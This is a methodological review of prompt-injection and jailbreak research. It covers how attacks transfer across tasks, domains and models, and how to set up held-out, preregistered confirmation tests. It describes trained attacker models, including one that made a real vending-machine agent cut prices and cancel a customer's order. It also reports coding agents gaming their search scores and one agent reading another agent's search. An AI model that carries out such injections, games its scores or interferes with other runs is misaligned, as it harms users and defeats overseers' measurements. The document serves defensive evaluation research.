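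Chen and colleagues also tested RL-Hammer, an earlier program that trains an attacker model, and its results show the effect of the domain more clearly. They trained it on 114 banking tasks against GPT-5-nano, then tested it on the same eight pairs. Its success rate on GPT-5-nano was 25% in all three runs, because it succeeded on both banking pairs and failed on all six pairs from other domains. Without a breakdown by domain, a reader might have mistaken the 25% for modest success in every domain.

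### Attackers that write a new message each time

Some trained attackers, such as IHO in the jailbreak tests, write a new message for each task, so testing them on held-out tasks measures their skill at writing attacks rather than how well one fixed message works.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker with 4 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each successful message. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They instead trained it against GPT-5-nano first, then Luna, and finally Terra. All the training used GitHub tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, which also has shopping and daily-life tasks.

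They tested the finished attacker on all three domains, against Luna and Terra as well as six models it had not trained on. The table shows the success rate of single messages.

| Target model | GitHub (used in training) | Daily life | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.3% | 75.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.2% | 17.9% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.2% | 14.4% | 2.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 23.1% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
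| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17.6% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.0% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 67.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with injection training | 41.4% | 67.4% | 36.1% |

The overall rates in the paper combine all three domains, so they include the training tasks. For Terra, the overall rates were 18.3% for a single message and 45.0% for at least one success in ten. The published percentages imply about 180 GitHub cases, 200 from daily life and 180 from shopping. Leaving out GitHub lowers the two rates to about 13% and 39%.

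Outside GitHub, the attacker lost a larger share of its success on most of the hard-to-attack models than on the easier ones. When it moved from GitHub to shopping tasks, it kept about two thirds of its success rate on GPT-5.6-Luna, a quarter on Terra and a twentieth on GPT-6-Luna. Gemini 3.6 Flash was an exception. It was the hardest model to attack on GitHub tasks, but the attacker still kept nearly half of its success rate.

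Part of this pattern comes from measuring the loss in percentages. An attack that nearly always works can become much weaker and still succeed most of the time. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell by a factor of about 3.8 on Luna and 4.8 on Terra, a much smaller difference than the percentages suggest. On GPT-6-Luna, however, the odds fell by a factor of nearly 40, so something about that model or those tasks must have made the attacks weaken much more when the domain changed.

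Shopping may also be a harder domain for any attacker. With the Qwen model, a standard attack text not adapted to these tasks worked on 6.0% of daily-life cases, 3.9% of GitHub cases and 0.6% of shopping cases. The trained attacker also did best on daily-life cases and worst on shopping cases with that model. The standard text never worked on the other new models, so it can't serve as a control for them. Yin and colleagues did not train an attacker on shopping tasks for comparison.

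They also tested their attackers in AgentDojo without further training. An attacker whose training stopped at Luna succeeded on Luna 41.7% of the time, down from 66.3% in AgentDyn. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded on Terra 10.4% of the time, down from 18.3%. The rate on Terra ranged from 3.4% for office work to 57.1% for Slack, so a different mix of domains could change the overall rate as much as the change of benchmark did. Slack was also the most vulnerable domain in Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B.

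OpenAI trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models, which learned to resist it as it improved (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). According to OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *GPT‑Red* (2026), it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from the public competition described earlier, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, but the target may not have been new, because GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

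GPT-Red could also try its messages on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting one. The 84% therefore shows that its search method works in new scenarios, but not whether a message found in one scenario would work in another. The same applies to a test on ten new data-theft tasks, where it could carry lessons from one task to the next. GPT-Red did about as well as an untrained GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks and better on the hard ones.

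In one case, attacks practised in a simulation also worked on a real system. GPT-Red practised on a simulated version of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. This is good evidence that the real agent was vulnerable, but one agent with a close simulation isn't enough to estimate how often attacks carry over from simulations to real systems.

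Wallace and colleagues also held out material when they trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red. They ranked attacks by their average success over several trials, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each domain, and the whole domain of coding agents, out of training. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the best case. The stronger half is a harder test, although some attacks will have ranked there partly by luck. Because the attacks came from GPT-Red's own searches, these results measure how well a defence generalises but not how well an attack works on tasks it was not written for.

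### New models

Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG attacks found on Qwen3-4B transfer to seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and kept only attacks that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

| Target model | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
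| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The selection raises the source rates. Over all 80 pairs, the single-task attacks succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% in the table. Most of that gap must come from leaving out attacks that never worked, but luck adds to it if the rates come from the same runs as the selection. An attack with a 20% chance of success on each run has a 74% chance of working at least once in six runs. Such attacks that pass this filter would average 27% in those six runs, but 20% in new ones. New runs on Qwen3-4B would therefore give a fairer baseline for measuring the loss.

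Even so, the difference between the larger Qwen models and the other companies' models is too large for selection to explain, since all of these models faced the same selected attacks. The universal attacks also kept more of their success within the Qwen family than the single-task attacks did. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three quarters of their success rate from the source model, compared with two fifths for the single-task attacks. This suggests that searching over many tasks also makes an attack less dependent on the exact model.

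The public competition provides a much larger set of replays. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 2,679 attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others, but left out the attacks involving screenshots for four models without image support.

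Every attack had succeeded once, but many failed when the organisers tried them again on the model they came from. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The repeat rate is therefore a better baseline for transfer than 100%. By that standard, the 44 attacks taken from Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, transferred well, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

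These replays changed the model but kept each attack in its original scenario, so they did not test the attacks on new tasks. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, so some attacks had already been fitted to several models before the replay. With only 44 attacks from Opus, a few skilled people or a few variations on one message could account for much of the result.

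One template from the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers found it by grouping successful attacks by similarity, which turned up 63 near-copies of it, all from one participant. The grouping left out failed attempts, so we can't tell how often the template would work in a randomly chosen scenario.

Korgul and colleagues found what looks like the same pattern, with attacks transferring from strong models to weak ones. They tested 630 fixed combinations of task and message on each of six models. Of the combinations that worked on GPT-5, an average of 82.5% also worked on each of the other models, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that an attacker should develop attacks on the most resistant model and can expect them to work on weaker ones.

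Much of this asymmetry arises because more combinations worked on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5. Of the combinations tested, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. The shared combinations make up 88.8% of GPT-5's total but only 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if every combination that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, the second figure would have been at most 29.3%. Any two models with different success rates will show this kind of asymmetry when they are tested on the same list of attacks.

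The overlap is much larger than chance would produce, but the messages may not be the main reason for it. The task stayed the same in each comparison, and 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved a button instead of a link. These may have been situations in which any agent was likely to click. The same messages might do much worse on other tasks. The competition's results are stronger evidence on this point because its attacks came from separate efforts against each model.

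Some of the best attacks are closely fitted to one model. In an early version of GPT-Red's training, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack nine models, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer well. The researchers also found that an attacker trained against models that didn't adapt became good at beating those models but did worse on others.

A trained attacker can lose much less effectiveness than a fixed attack text when the target model changes. Yin and colleagues' attacker had an overall success rate of 21.4% on GPT-6-Luna, which it had never attacked before, compared with 18.3% on Terra, its last training target. Its rates on the other new models ranged from 6.6% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 71.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so success depended at least as much on the model's resistance as on whether the model was new.

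Updates to a model can also reduce an attack's success. After further training on GitHub tasks against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded 61.9% of the time on that model and 45.4% of the time on the next version, 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. A new search for attacks would probably recover some of the lost success. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, none worked, but GPT-Red still had some success in the same scenarios, at a rate below 4%, when it could search for new attacks.

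### Which changes cost the most success

The next table compares results before and after a single kind of change. The rates for Hofer and colleagues' training domains are estimates, obtained by removing travel from the overall rates. Success rates are not comparable between studies, but the share of an attack's success rate that remains after the change gives a rough idea of how much the change weakens it.

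| What changed | Attack and target | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three domains to travel | Universal messages on Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues | About 46% | About 42% | About 90% |
| Three domains to travel | Universal messages on GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues | About 6% | 0% | None |
| GitHub to shopping | Trained attacker on GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues | 29.2% | 7.9% | 27% |
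| AgentDyn to AgentDojo | Trained attacker on GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues | 18.3% | 10.4% | 57% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 to 1.3 | Trained attacker, Yin and colleagues | 61.9% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B | Universal GCG texts, Hofer and colleagues | 47.5% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 | Universal GCG texts, Hofer and colleagues | 47.5% | Below 2% | Below 5% |

Fixed texts lost effectiveness most consistently when they were used against another family of models. Gibberish found on a small open model was nearly useless against most of the commercial ones. The effect of a new domain varied far more, from almost no loss on Qwen3-4B to complete failure on GPT-5. New tasks within a familiar domain reduced effectiveness the least, with no clear loss on GPT-5 and only a small one on Qwen3-4B for messages written by a language model.

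Changing both the model and the task can reduce an attacker's success more than either change alone would suggest. Yin and colleagues' attacker still succeeded on 17.6% of GitHub cases against a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and on 7.9% of cases in a new task, shopping, against a familiar model, Terra. On shopping cases against GLM-5.3-Flash, where both were new, it succeeded on 0.3%.

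## What happens when AI agents search for the attacks?

Attackers such as GPT-Red write attack messages. A coding agent can write the program that searches for those messages, then run it, read the score and revise the program, for hundreds of rounds without human help. The winner's curse then applies to whole attack methods as well as to single messages. The agent can overfit to the test cases, and because it controls the code, it can also raise its score by picking lucky random seeds, getting around limits on computing power or exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule.

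An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, shows that an agent can improve the measure it is given without improving on withheld data. The researchers asked a coding agent to find a way to choose 32 of 107 tasks that would predict a model's score on all 107. The agent saw only the average prediction error on six models. Over 34 versions, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

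Larger evaluation sets give more protection against overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents train models on eight ordinary machine-learning tasks, with validation sets that mostly held 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and found little overfitting. Agents that saw only whether each new model had beaten the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. Agents overfitted heavily only when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Under those conditions, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Attack searches usually have far fewer cases than these validation sets.

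### A search on a single request

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published methods for finding attack suffixes. Most, like GCG, need access to the target model's internal calculations. In each round, the agent reads the earlier code and results, writes a new method, runs it within a fixed computing budget and uses the result to plan the next one. The score is the loss, which falls towards zero as the target becomes more likely to produce the output the attacker wants.

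The main target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeds if the model labels a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. Each method searched for a new suffix for every test request, with 300 times the computing budget of the development runs. As with IHO, the test measures the method rather than a fixed attack text. The researchers ran the whole search twice, and the second agent could not see the first one's results.

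| Method | Loss on the search request | Loss on 40 new requests | Success on 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO (published earlier) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC (published earlier) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG (best older method) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's method, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's method, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The loss on the search request predicted success on other requests poorly. TAO had the lowest loss on that request but the lowest success rate on the others. The older methods predate this search, so overfitting by the agent can't explain the large gap between their two losses. The search request may have been easy for them.

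In a second experiment, the agents developed methods for making a model produce random strings. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the older methods on Qwen2.5-7B with Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings, using 100 trials per method. The loss on the strings used for tuning kept falling, while the loss on new strings levelled off. Some of the tuned settings also helped only on that model. For one method, ADC, tuning lowered the loss on new strings from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen2.5-7B but raised it on all four other models, for example from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2 7B.

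The agents' methods carried over better, but not to every model. Claude's version 82 tied for the lowest average loss across the five models. But on Llama 2 7B its loss was 4.49, compared with 3.41 for an untuned older method, even though Llama 2 had been one of the models in the search.

Version 82 also produced the paper's strongest evidence of generalisation. The researchers used it for prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them, and it succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. Neither the model nor the task had been part of the search. Version 82 also had the lowest search loss of Claude's methods, so choosing by search loss alone would have picked it without using the injection results. A real attacker might succeed less often, because the researchers fed the attacks to the model as numerical codes, and some may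 not convert back to the same codes when sent as ordinary text.

### Gaming the search score

Late in the first run against the safeguard model, at about version 95, the agent began to game the score. It used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds and kept the best, and started each attempt from the best suffix of the previous one, which got around the computing limit. The lowest loss listed for a legitimate method in that run is 1.19, measured on the small development budget. Choosing seeds lowered it to 0.60, and reusing earlier suffixes lowered it to 0.03. None of this helped on the held-out requests. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), research loops with a single score are known to game it in similar ways, such as changing seeds or narrowing the validation set.

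Testing on held-out cases can't catch every kind of gaming. When GPT-5.5 ran the random-string search, it found within eight attempts that it could put the desired output into the starting input. Its method had a loss of 0.09 on the search strings and 0.04 on new ones, lower than any other agent's method. The trick worked on every string, so only a different task exposed it, when the method did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the best tuned older method. The researchers left the method out of their main comparison and told the agent to stop using the trick. Held-out cases can also miss a search that exploits its judge's errors, if the same judge scores them.

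Agents can also make separate runs less independent than they look. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 found a Claude search running on the same machines, read its current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. If they had not noticed the interference, similar results from the two agents would have looked like independent confirmation.

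Gaming doesn't always get worse as a search goes on. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own code over many generations. The researchers kept the score used to select agents separate from the feedback each agent used while working. They then tested the agents on 38 programming cases of a kind not used in selection. The original agent gamed the score on 55% of them, and a much later version did so on 32%. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the drop, and with so few cases, each rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

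### When held-out requests choose the winner

The 80% success rate in *Claudini* comes from requests that the agent never saw, but those requests helped choose the method. For each run of 100 rounds, the table reports the method with the highest success rate on the 40 held-out requests. In the first run, this was version 53. Choosing by search loss would have picked a different method, because version 53's loss was 1.20 and version 33's was 1.19. An appendix gives version 53's success rate as 40% instead of 75%, perhaps because the 40% was left over from an earlier version of the paper.

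The same arithmetic as for single attacks gives a rough estimate of the possible bias. If ten methods each have a true success rate of 70% and their results are independent, the best will score about 81% on 40 requests. The real bias is probably smaller, because methods from one run share much of their code and face the same requests.

Selection can't explain the whole lead over the older methods. Even if 100 methods all had a true success rate of 48%, the best would score less than 70% on average. I-GCG's 48% is the highest of 33 scores on the same requests, so it is probably a little too high as well.

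An 80% success rate on 40 requests is 32 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%. This interval accounts for chance in the selection of test requests, but not for the choice among methods. The first run's 75% is only two successes fewer, so the results don't show which run found the better method.

Choosing a method on held-out requests does much less damage than searching on them, for a reason that *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) explains. If the held-out set only chooses among N finished programs, a standard result limits how far any of their scores is likely to be from its true rate. With m independent test cases, all N scores are within

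√(ln(2N/δ) / (2m))

of their true rates with probability at least 1 − δ. For 40 requests and δ = 0.05, this margin is 21 points for one program and 32 points for 100. With 1,000 requests, it is about 6 points even for 100 programs. These are worst-case limits, so typical errors are smaller. If the agent had used the same 40 requests during its search, the guarantee would have to cover every program it could have written.

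For the random strings, the researchers compared agents by a cleaner rule, reporting each agent's version with the lowest loss on the search strings. Claude's version 82 had a loss of 0.12 on those strings and 0.26 on new ones. The 0.26 is free of selection bias because the new strings had no influence on the choice. The rule also makes overfitting visible, as with the best version from another agent, GLM-5.1, which had a loss of 1.89 on the search strings and 3.64 on new ones.

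A third set of requests would have given the safeguard result the same protection. The agent would search on the first set, and the researchers would choose one method on the second and test only that method on the third. The new success rate might still be close to 80%, but none of it would come from choosing and measuring the method on the same requests. With 200 requests in the third set, the 95% interval would extend about 5 or 6 percentage points either side of the measured rate.

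The choice of final entry can matter a lot when agents enter machine-learning competitions. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from better entries and some from luck in the test scores.

### Separating the search from the test

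*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) kept the search and the test further apart. In the experiments, GPT-5 designs whole red-teaming systems, in which language models write jailbreaks, read the target's replies and try again. It writes three systems in each of ten generations. The search scores each system on 16 requests, scores the best of the three on 50, and adds that one to an archive that later generations build on. All these requests come from the training portion of the HarmBench benchmark.

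After the search, the researchers tested the best systems on held-out HarmBench requests, on two other request collections, against commercial models and with a second judge. They ran each test with three random seeds. The systems succeeded on every request in the two other collections. On the held-out HarmBench requests, the success rate rose over the generations along with the search score, which suggests that the search found real improvements.

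The paper's headline success rates are 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B. It is unclear whether these were measured on the requests used in the search or on the held-out requests, because the paper describes each rate by the generation in which the search reached it.

The HarmBench classifier had guided the search, and the finished systems could also query it during the test and keep trying until it reported a success. As a check, five people labelled 200 responses. The classifier had marked 151 of these as successes, and the published error rates imply that the annotators' majority vote gave 148, so the classifier's mistakes almost cancelled out. But it accepted a quarter of the responses that the annotators rejected, which would matter much more on a model that usually resists attack.

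For commercial models, the main table gives the results of the system designed against Llama 2, which succeeded on 100% of requests on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. A system designed against Qwen3 succeeded on 70% and 44%, respectively. The difference is too large to be mostly luck, but the first system also used far more queries per success, an average of 324 compared with 49.

*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses the term "certify-after-search" for freezing a choice after the search ends and testing it once on held-out data. The alternative is to limit what the search can learn from the held-out data, as Bertran and colleagues did.

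### New candidates or re-tests?

During a search, an agent also has to decide whether to use its next test on a new candidate or on checking a promising one. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measures how language models make this choice in simulated laboratory experiments. These experiments are not attacks, but in both cases a high score can come from a good candidate or a lucky one.

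Each agent gets 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to search 160,000 candidates, of which only 7% work at all. A reading is the candidate's true value plus random noise of about 7%, and about 15% of measurements fail. At the end, the agent picks one candidate and is scored on its true value. Karim and Keon compared five models with simple fixed strategies, including one that re-tests its current best candidate once per round and uses its other three measurements to try small changes to it. These are the results on an artificial set of candidates, where the best possible value is 8.76:

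| Agent or strategy | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Fixed strategy | 24% | 7.87 |

The fixed strategy beat all five models. The three that re-tested most were good at picking the best candidate they had measured, but they had measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried about as wide a range as the fixed strategy, but in 78% of its searches it had measured its final pick only once, so it often picked a candidate that had scored well by chance.

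Most instructions made little difference. Giving the three heavy re-testers a running summary of their readings, or a description of how the candidates' values were related, changed their share of re-tests by at most 5 points. When told that readings were noisy and that averaging reduces the error, they re-tested slightly more, but their picks did not reliably improve. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates helped much more. It cut their share of re-tests by 18 to 31 points and, on real protein data, improved the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units.

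Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches, replacing the last round with re-tests of the top three candidates. This recovered about 23% of the value the model had lost by picking the wrong candidate. Replacing the last two rounds recovered about 27%. By then, the model had dozens of candidates it had measured only once, too many to check in four or eight measurements. Karim and Keon suggest re-testing a leading candidate in every round, then the top few at the end.

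Telling DeepSeek V3.1 exactly how to choose its final candidate at first seemed to improve its picks by 0.070. This was the only one of six planned comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When Karim and Keon repeated the comparison with 120 new random seeds, the improvement was 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.052. The average with the instruction was the same as before, but the average without it had risen, so the original runs without it had probably scored low by chance.

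The best amount of re-testing depends on the noise and on how close the top candidates are. On two sets of real protein data, the best fixed strategies hardly re-tested. Re-testing began to help only when the noise was about four times higher on one set and eight times higher on the other. Attack scores can be that noisy. If an attack with a 20% success rate is tested on 20 cases, the standard deviation of its measured rate is 45% of the true rate, about six times the noise in these simulations. Attack searches may therefore need more re-testing than the protein searches did.

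Checking each apparent improvement during a search doesn't necessarily lead to a better final result. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose the best new instruction on half of the tasks and kept it only if it also beat the current one on the other half. The final instructions were no better than when the search accepted every apparent improvement. To measure the gain fairly, they scored the first and final instructions on 64 tasks that the search had not used for selection. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

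## How is a confirmation test set up and fixed in advance?

A confirmation test needs cases that were not used in the search and a frozen protocol, a written test plan that the team completes before seeing any results on those cases. The plan fixes the attack and the scoring rules, so the team can't adjust them to suit the results.

### Dividing the material

Before the search starts, the team divides its requests or tasks into three sets. It writes and improves attacks on the search set, chooses among the best few on the validation set, and measures the winner on the test set. With only two sets, the team has to use the second both to pick the winner and to measure it, as *Claudini* did with its 40 requests. The best validation score will still be a little too high because of the winner's curse, but this doesn't matter if the team reports only the test score.

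*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) built an early version of this division into a public benchmark. It splits 510 harmful requests into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Developers of attacks and defences may not tune on the test requests, or on other requests with the same meaning. Because there are only two lists, a team that wants separate requests for searching and for choosing among finalists has to divide the 100 validation requests again.

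HarmBench also has two judges. An attack program can use the validation judge to check its progress, while the test judge is only for the final score. The judges were built from different language models, and the validation judge was trained on half of the test judge's training examples. Mazeika and colleagues report that the validation judge agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time and made 51 errors, while the test judge agreed 93.2% of the time and made 41. These figures are not quite consistent, since 51 errors on about 600 labelled responses would mean 91.5% agreement. The researchers took the 26 errors that both made as a sign that the two judges were distinct enough.

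If the two judges' errors were independent, they would share only three or four. Instead, the test judge repeated about half of the validation judge's errors, so a search that exploits the validation judge's mistakes could carry many of them into the final score. A program that checks what the agent did, or a group of people reading the responses, gives more independent verdicts than a second model trained on some of the same examples.

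*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) shows how far two judges can differ. GASP trains a language model to write jailbreak suffixes, guided by the researchers' own judge. With ten attempts per request, its success rate on three Llama models was 64% to 71% according to that judge, but 31% to 34% according to StrongREJECT, a judge from another group. For AdvPrompter, an older program that the GASP judge had not guided, the two judges were never more than 4 points apart, although AdvPrompter's success rates were all under 20%. The ten attempts may have given GASP more chances to benefit from its own judge's errors, since the two judges were within 6 points when GASP had only one attempt. The judges may also have different standards.

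### Leakage between separate lists

A search set and a test set can have no request in common and still overlap heavily. Suppose a collection has 100 topics, with five differently worded requests on each, and a team randomly splits the requests evenly between the two sets. The chance that at least one of a test request's four near-duplicates is in the search set is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the attack works on 50% of requests about topics in the search set and 20% of requests about new topics, the test will give a success rate of about 48%. This kind of overlap is called leakage, and it makes a held-out result look better than it should.

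The remedy is to group the requests first and then assign each group to a single set. Requests about the same topic go into the same set, as do inboxes built from the same template. A program can rank pairs across the sets by how similar they are in wording or meaning, and a person can read the closest ones. Attackers' goals need to be split the same way, because if every test task reuses a goal from the search, the test can't show whether the attack works with new goals.

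The groups should be as broad as the claim requires. The HarmBench lists contain a similar mix of topics by design, so a good test score supports a claim about new requests on familiar topics. A claim about new topics requires keeping whole topics out of the search, and the same applies to domains. Hofer and colleagues' universal attacks on GPT-5 did well on new combinations of task and goal but never worked on travel bookings, and a random split of all their tasks would have hidden that failure.

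Splitting by source is stricter still, because requests written by other people for another purpose are less likely to share the same habits of phrasing. But the new requests may also be harder. Basani and Zhang trained GASP on 519 requests based on the AdvBench benchmark and tested it on 100 requests chosen to be unlike them. All the attacks they compared did worse than in earlier papers, and Basani and Zhang think this is probably because the requests were unfamiliar.

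Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole drop. GCG runs a new search for every request, so it has no training requests to be fitted to, yet its success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 46% on AdvBench to 5% on the new set. GASP's rate with one attempt fell less, from 24% to 9%. The new requests must have been harder for some other reason. A team that changes the source of its requests should therefore run at least one untrained attack on both sets as a control for difficulty.

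Test material can also leak through people and files. Someone who has read the test inboxes may unintentionally write attacks that suit them, and a coding agent with access to the whole disk can read the inboxes directly. The simplest protection is for someone outside the search team to keep the test set on a separate machine.

### What to fix before the test

The plan starts with the exact attack text and where it goes in the prompt or email. It also gives the rule that selected this attack, such as the highest success rate on the validation set, with ties going to the shorter text. Without such a rule, a team could test three finalists and later claim it had chosen the best one in advance. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents that also asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. These counts show readers how large the search was, although a large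 search doesn't bias a test on fresh cases.

For the target model, Vaccaro asks for the exact version and date of access, or a fingerprint of the model file if the model is open. The team should also log which model produced each response. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how the software around a model affects its scores on safety tests, and had to discard 2,000 responses because a different version of Gemini had produced them.

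Settings that look like technical details can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum response length alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. They fixed the maximum at 512 tokens for everyone. Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens for direct questions and 2,048 for the more complex set-ups, but a configuration error applied the lower limit to all of them.

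The judge's version, instructions and cutoff belong in the plan too. In Gringras's study, replacing the planned judge with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

The plan then lists the cases, the number of attempts on each, and the reasons for leaving a case out. These reasons need particular care, because it is easy to find a fault in a case that gave an unwanted result. A refusal counts as a failed attack, so it is not a reason to exclude the case. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses under a rule written in advance, and 519 of them had used up the whole token limit. In an attack test, such a response could be a technical fault or a sign that the attack had confused the model, so the plan must specify how to count it. Thomas and colleagues retried each unusable response once before excluding it, and dropped any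 model with more than half of its responses unusable.

The last items in the plan are the main measure and the result that will count as success. A study can produce many defensible numbers. The preregistered study *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reported success rates from 70.9% to 100% against one safety classifier, depending on the test items and the choice of attack. Unless a plan names one figure as the main result, the largest is likely to get the most prominence.

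Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, shows what happens with and without such a plan. The study tests an agent that looks for security holes in practice websites and a second model that checks its findings before they go into the report. In a 15-run pilot, each of five versions of the system ran three times, and every run of the full system scored higher than every run without the checking stage. If two versions perform equally well, one version's three runs will all beat the other's in 2 of the 20 possible orderings. The five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone should produce about one such result, and the pilot had one. The scoring rules were also fitted to the wording of the findings in those 15 runs.

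Moutesidis then wrote a plan for 20 new runs that specified the measures, the statistical tests and an exclusion rule. A run could be excluded only if the infrastructure failed, and none was excluded. The main measure was the number of findings the system rejected before reporting. The median was 2 per run with the checking stage and 0 without it, a result that was close to guaranteed because the stage is meant to reject findings. Fixing a plan in advance stops a team from switching measures, but the team still has to choose a measure that could have come out differently. The share of reported findings that were real was more informative, and its median rose from 35% to 47% with the checking stage. However, a model from the same family as the agent judged which findings were real, and the planned check by people had not yet taken place.

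In a third study, with 40 runs, the full system had to keep at least 90% of the real findings, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 90%. The system kept 76 of 81 (93.8%), but the lower end was 87.5%, so it failed. Without a written rule, it would have been easy to report 93.8% as a pass.

### Showing that the plan came first

A plan is more convincing if outsiders can check when the team wrote it. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted store a copy with a date that the researchers can't change. Gringras used OSF, and Thomas and colleagues used AsPredicted.

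A team that doesn't want to publish a working attack can publish a hash of it instead, which is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the team can release the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare the two to check that the file hasn't changed. If the attack is short enough to guess, the team should add some random characters to the file before computing the hash. The team also needs to put the hash somewhere with a reliable date, because the hash alone doesn't show when the file was made.

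*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), a study of how small models repair faulty programs, used hashes and an internal plan, with dates from version-control software. This leaves a detailed record, but the owner of such a record can usually rewrite it, so it is weaker evidence than an outside registry.

Even a public registration can't prove that nobody ran the test beforehand. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, which makes cheating riskier but not impossible. The economist John Horton and colleagues see little point in registering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because it makes unreported trials so easy.

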